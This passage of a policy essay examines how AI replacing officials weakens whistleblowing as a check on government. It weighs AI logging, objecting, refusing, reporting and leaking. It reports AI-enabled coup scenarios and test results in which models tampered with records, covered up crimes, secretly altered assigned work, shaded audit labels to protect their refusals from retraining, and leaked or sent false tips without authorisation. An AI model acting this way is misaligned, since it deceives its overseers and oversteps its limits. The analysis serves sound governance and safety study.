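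*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A harder problem is that oil does not always have the effect the argument predicts. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Governments also court pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. So citizens can keep their influence without being economically useful, as long as elections are honest. But honest elections need officials who will count the votes correctly and soldiers who will obey the winner, so replacing those people with AI is more dangerous than losing citizens' taxes.

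### A coup without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even a dictator relies on soldiers and civil servants. Someone planning a coup has to recruit some of them, and any of them may refuse or warn others. AI systems loyal to one person would remove the need to recruit anybody. After the coup, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

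An AI system could assist a coup even if its developer didn't build it for one. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first, and the robots obey some illegal orders. Davidson and his coauthors therefore want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Their full scenario assumes robots that can replace soldiers. Replacing the officials who read a ministry's files takes only software, so a ministry could lose the people who might expose wrongdoing long before an army replaces its soldiers.

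Human refusal is not always a good thing or a strong check. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many Southern officials obstructed the ruling for years. Most people also obey most orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Józefów, Poland, told his men to shoot the village's Jews, but let older men who did not feel up to it step aside. About a dozen of some 500 did so at first. Most of the others took part in killing about 1,500 people. A few refusals seldom stop an abuse if others are willing to do the work, but one person leaking it may be enough to stop it.

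### How the number of witnesses affects exposure

Suppose n people know of an abuse and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The second column of the table gives the results. If a ministry replaces 200 analysts with a language model and 12 people, the chance of exposure falls from 87 percent to 11 percent.

| People who know | Each leaks independently (1%) | Leaks depend on the workplace |
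|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% |
| 12 | 11% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that everyone understands what they have seen, that the 1 percent covers the whole life of the program, that the public believes the first leak, and that witnesses decide independently. The last assumption is usually wrong, because colleagues share managers, training and fears. In the third column, nobody in nine out of ten workplaces would ever leak, while each person in the tenth has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The average is still 1 percent per person, but 100 witnesses give only a 10 percent chance of exposure. Extra witnesses raise the chance of exposure most when they come from different offices and professions.

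People may also wait for each other to leak, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If everyone thinks exposure is worth twice the harm they would suffer by leaking, and each calculates how likely the others are to act, five people expose the abuse 58 percent of the time and 100 people only 50 percent. Real leakers probably calculate less. But a minister who picks five loyalists also makes each witness less likely to leak. If each of them has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of exposure is about half a percent.

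A smaller staff also makes it easier to protect legitimate secrets, such as an honest army's plans. Adding copies of an AI system does not add witnesses the way adding people does, because copies of one model share the same training and will tend to make the same decision.

### Keeping a record and objecting

In place of the officials who served as witnesses, an AI system could keep a record, object to a superior, refuse, report to an authorized overseer, or tell the public. These responses can be combined, but each gives the software more power than the one before.

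Forethought proposes logging all government use of AI and treating the logs as federal records. Keeping a log doesn't require judging who is in the wrong, and a mistaken entry is not a false accusation. Forethought also notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they often write out their reasoning. But logs only help if somebody reads them, and officials who expect their logs to be read may stop asking the AI useful questions.

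The system must also be unable to alter the log, because models sometimes destroy evidence. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), the chief executive of a fictional firm harms an employee who has found fraud, then tells an AI agent to delete the evidence. The paper reports that some agents explicitly covered up the crimes. In another fictional case, from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the founder of a failing company hides a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

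German law gives officials a formal way to object, called the duty of remonstration. A federal civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must tell the immediate superior at once. If that superior upholds the order and the doubts remain, the civil servant must raise them with the next superior up. If the second superior also confirms the order, in writing on request, the civil servant has to obey but no longer bears responsibility for the act. The exceptions are orders that violate human dignity and orders that the civil servant can recognize as a crime or a punishable offense.

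This procedure would suit software well. Its main benefit is that a named person who has read the objection and signed the order anyway can stand trial. It also gives a superior who issued the order by mistake a chance to withdraw it, though one who meant it learns only that the system flagged it. Colleagues take a civil servant's objection seriously because objecting puts a career at risk. A model has no career to risk and could object to forty orders in a morning, and officials would soon approve them all without reading the objections. The ministry should therefore reserve written confirmation for serious matters, such as a possible crime or a danger to health.

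### Refusing

An open refusal discloses nothing and leaves the minister free to do the work himself. Developers' rules also favor refusal. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted by Lynch and colleagues, "raising concerns or declining to continue" is preferable to drastic action by the model alone. Refusal is much more powerful for software than for people because copies of a model share the same training. Twelve policemen who step aside barely slow a battalion, but if one copy of a model refuses to compile a list of the government's critics, the other copies will probably refuse too.

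A model's refusal can take effect everywhere at once, which is a strength but also the main argument against allowing it. A model that mistook a vaccination campaign for an abuse could stop it in every town on the same morning. Refusal should therefore cover only clear cases, and a ministry needs people who can still do urgent work without the system. Refusal also leaves the public unaware of what the model was asked to do.

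A refusal must be honest to be useful. In another of Lynch and colleagues' tests, a project lead told AI agents to run an experiment that the agents had grounds to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the work in 11 of 20 runs while making it look legitimate. If an AI did this with a minister's instructions, neither the minister nor voters could tell what the government had done.

### Reporting to an authorized overseer

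An overseer with a legal right to the facts can check a report before it harms anyone, and can investigate improper secrecy without exposing legitimate secrets. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system report first to the organization's own compliance office, and then to an independent auditor or a regulator if that fails or the matter is urgent. Someone would check that the claim fits the reliable evidence before opening a case. Similarly, the law tends to protect human whistleblowers when they report on appropriate topics and follow established procedures, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

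Slavkovik and colleagues concede that their proposal is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing, which normally means breaking a duty of secrecy. For a government system this is an advantage. If ministries know from a statute that their systems will report certain events to a certain committee, those reports break no such duty. Forethought also wants systems to flag suspicious AI behavior automatically to congressional committees or to a body like the court that supervises intelligence surveillance.

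Officials could keep their worst plans away from an AI system that reports to an overseer, but they would then need human helpers again, any of whom might leak the plans. The greater weakness is that a president may be able to fire the overseer, or his party may control it. Reports should therefore go to at least two bodies appointed by different people, including members of the opposition.

### Disclosing to the public

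Telling the public is the only one of the five responses that still works when every overseer has failed. The debate over when it is right has centered on Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden. In 1971 Ellsberg gave The New York Times the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that showed several administrations had misled the public. He had first tried to persuade senators to release it, and he held back the volumes on peace negotiations. He surrendered and stood trial, until a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. In 2013 Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave reporters documents revealing the agency's bulk collection of phone records, and he ended up in Russia. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorize the program. But the House intelligence committee complained that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans'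 privacy.

Ellsberg disagreed with people who excuse him but not Snowden because he faced trial. He had been free on bail and able to speak while he waited, and he thought Snowden would not have been. The philosopher Candice Delmas called unauthorized leaks a kind of political vigilantism, since the leaker takes a decision the law gives to someone else. She still thought them justified if they expose serious wrongdoing, or policies the public ought to debate, and if the leaker takes care to limit the harm. Sagar, who doubted the other checks on secret-keepers, also wants leakers to give their names so people can judge their motives.

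An AI system would struggle to meet these conditions. Ellsberg knew the war firsthand and spent more than a year looking for an alternative to leaking, whereas a model may know only the files it is given. He also risked life in prison, which was good evidence of his sincerity, while a model risks nothing. A model learns what should be exposed from a company's training, and if that training is wrong, it could publish secrets that nobody can take back.

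The case in favor is that cleared overseers accepted the phone records program for years, and it might have continued without a leak. If software replaces everyone who could have leaked, that remedy disappears. But a government can preserve it by keeping human witnesses, and public disclosure should stay with them. A legislature could require that people from several offices know of every secret program, and protect those who report abuses. If each person decides independently, as in the model above, it takes 69 people with a 1 percent chance of leaking to make exposure more likely than not, but only 14 with a 5 percent chance. Better protection can make up for a smaller staff by making each person more likely to leak, though it may also expose some legitimate secrets.

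### What models do when they suspect wrongdoing

In 2025 the developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, which tests how readily AI models report wrongdoing to outsiders. Willison explains that it counts attempts to contact government agencies or the media but not emails to a company's own compliance staff. It therefore cannot show whether a model would have used the proper channel. That July, Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reported Browne's finding.

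A year later, leaks were rare in a test by Lynch and colleagues. They put 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a false safety claim. The company's leaders told the model to drop its objections. The models sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of its 20 runs, no other model did so more than once, and Grok 4.3 never did. The two tests differ, but the contrast in their results suggests that a developer can make a model willing or unwilling to report abuses from one version to the next. A ministry that relied on its system to expose abuses could lose that protection in a routine update.

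The low count leaves out subtler cases, such as a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant junior employee evidence, reminded her what was at stake and helped word her message to outside researchers, while repeatedly telling her that the choice was hers. Because models can be very persuasive, a rule that leaves disclosure to people also has to stop models from recruiting them to disclose information.

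The same model also behaved differently across runs of the same scenario. In the case of the founder who hid a payment, GPT-5.5 helped him in some runs, refused in others, and in at least one warned his investors from his own laptop. Neither citizens nor officials can rely on a check this inconsistent. These results have limits, since Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and 20 runs are too few to rank models. The wrongdoing in the safety scenario was also real, so that test does not measure how often a model would accuse an innocent person.

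A model assigned to audit another model's logs may shade its findings to protect conduct it favors. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether an AI system had followed its operator's instructions, using cases in which the system had refused on ethical grounds to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 percent of its answers when the prompt said that a truthful label would help train such refusals away. The figure was 17 percent when the prompt reversed the consequence, and a stricter definition cut the original 86 percent to 7 percent. Inspectors should therefore give an auditing model narrow factual questions and check a sample of its answers by hand.

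### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages, including one on this site, and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the tip form, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

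Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases found had minimal real-world impact. The model in the form incident did not suspect a crime, so the incident is poor evidence of how well models judge wrongdoing. But it does show that a model with access to a public form can accidentally send investigators false information, and that almost twelve weeks may pass before anyone tells them it is false. Overseers therefore need a separate, authenticated channel for reports from government systems, and those systems should have no access to any other reporting channel.

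### Repeated errors and planted evidence

A small error rate in reporting abuse becomes a large problem when one model does much of a government's work. Suppose its copies handle ten million tasks a day, 100 of which involve real abuse. If the model reports 90 percent of the abuses and wrongly reports one innocent task in a thousand, overseers will receive 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones every day. For half the reports to be correct, the model could wrongly report no more than about one innocent task in 110,000. The false reports would also cluster, because a model that misreads one common payment code will report every office that uses it, whereas a thousand clerks would make different mistakes.

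Officials can also mislead an AI system with false information. A minister's aide who wanted to ruin a rival could place a forged memo in the files and wait for the system to report the rival. Or the aide could tell the system that the regulator already knows about a problem, so that it reports nothing. Models often have no way to check such claims. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Claude models that acted against real computer systems after evaluators mistakenly told them that they were in a simulation. The false information doesn't fully explain their behavior, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still acted when the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real.

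An overseer should treat a report from an AI system as a reason to investigate, never as proof. The report should include the original documents and show who added each one and when. An investigator can then call the supposed author of a document to confirm that they wrote it, which the system could not do.

### The water case

Ten years ago, perhaps thirty people in the ministry would have handled the laboratory finding, including clerks, analysts and typists. Now the AI system reads it, and only five people know about it. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does has fallen from about 26 percent to 5 percent.

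The law can make up for much of this loss without requiring the system to judge the minister. It could require the system to send the regulator any result that exceeds a safety limit, along with the original file, if the ministry has not warned residents within a day. The regulator would then call the laboratory to confirm the result, which would expose a forgery. An aide could not prevent the report by telling the system that residents already knew, because the rule would depend on a published warning. The laboratory could also send every result directly to the regulator, so that the check did not depend on the ministry's software.

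When the system refuses to write the denial, it should save the request where the ministry cannot delete it and ask for the minister's written decision on whether to warn the town. If the regulator then does nothing, the technician who tested the water may decide to tell a newspaper what she found. The system should not suggest this to her, and it should not help the minister find out who called if the law protects her.
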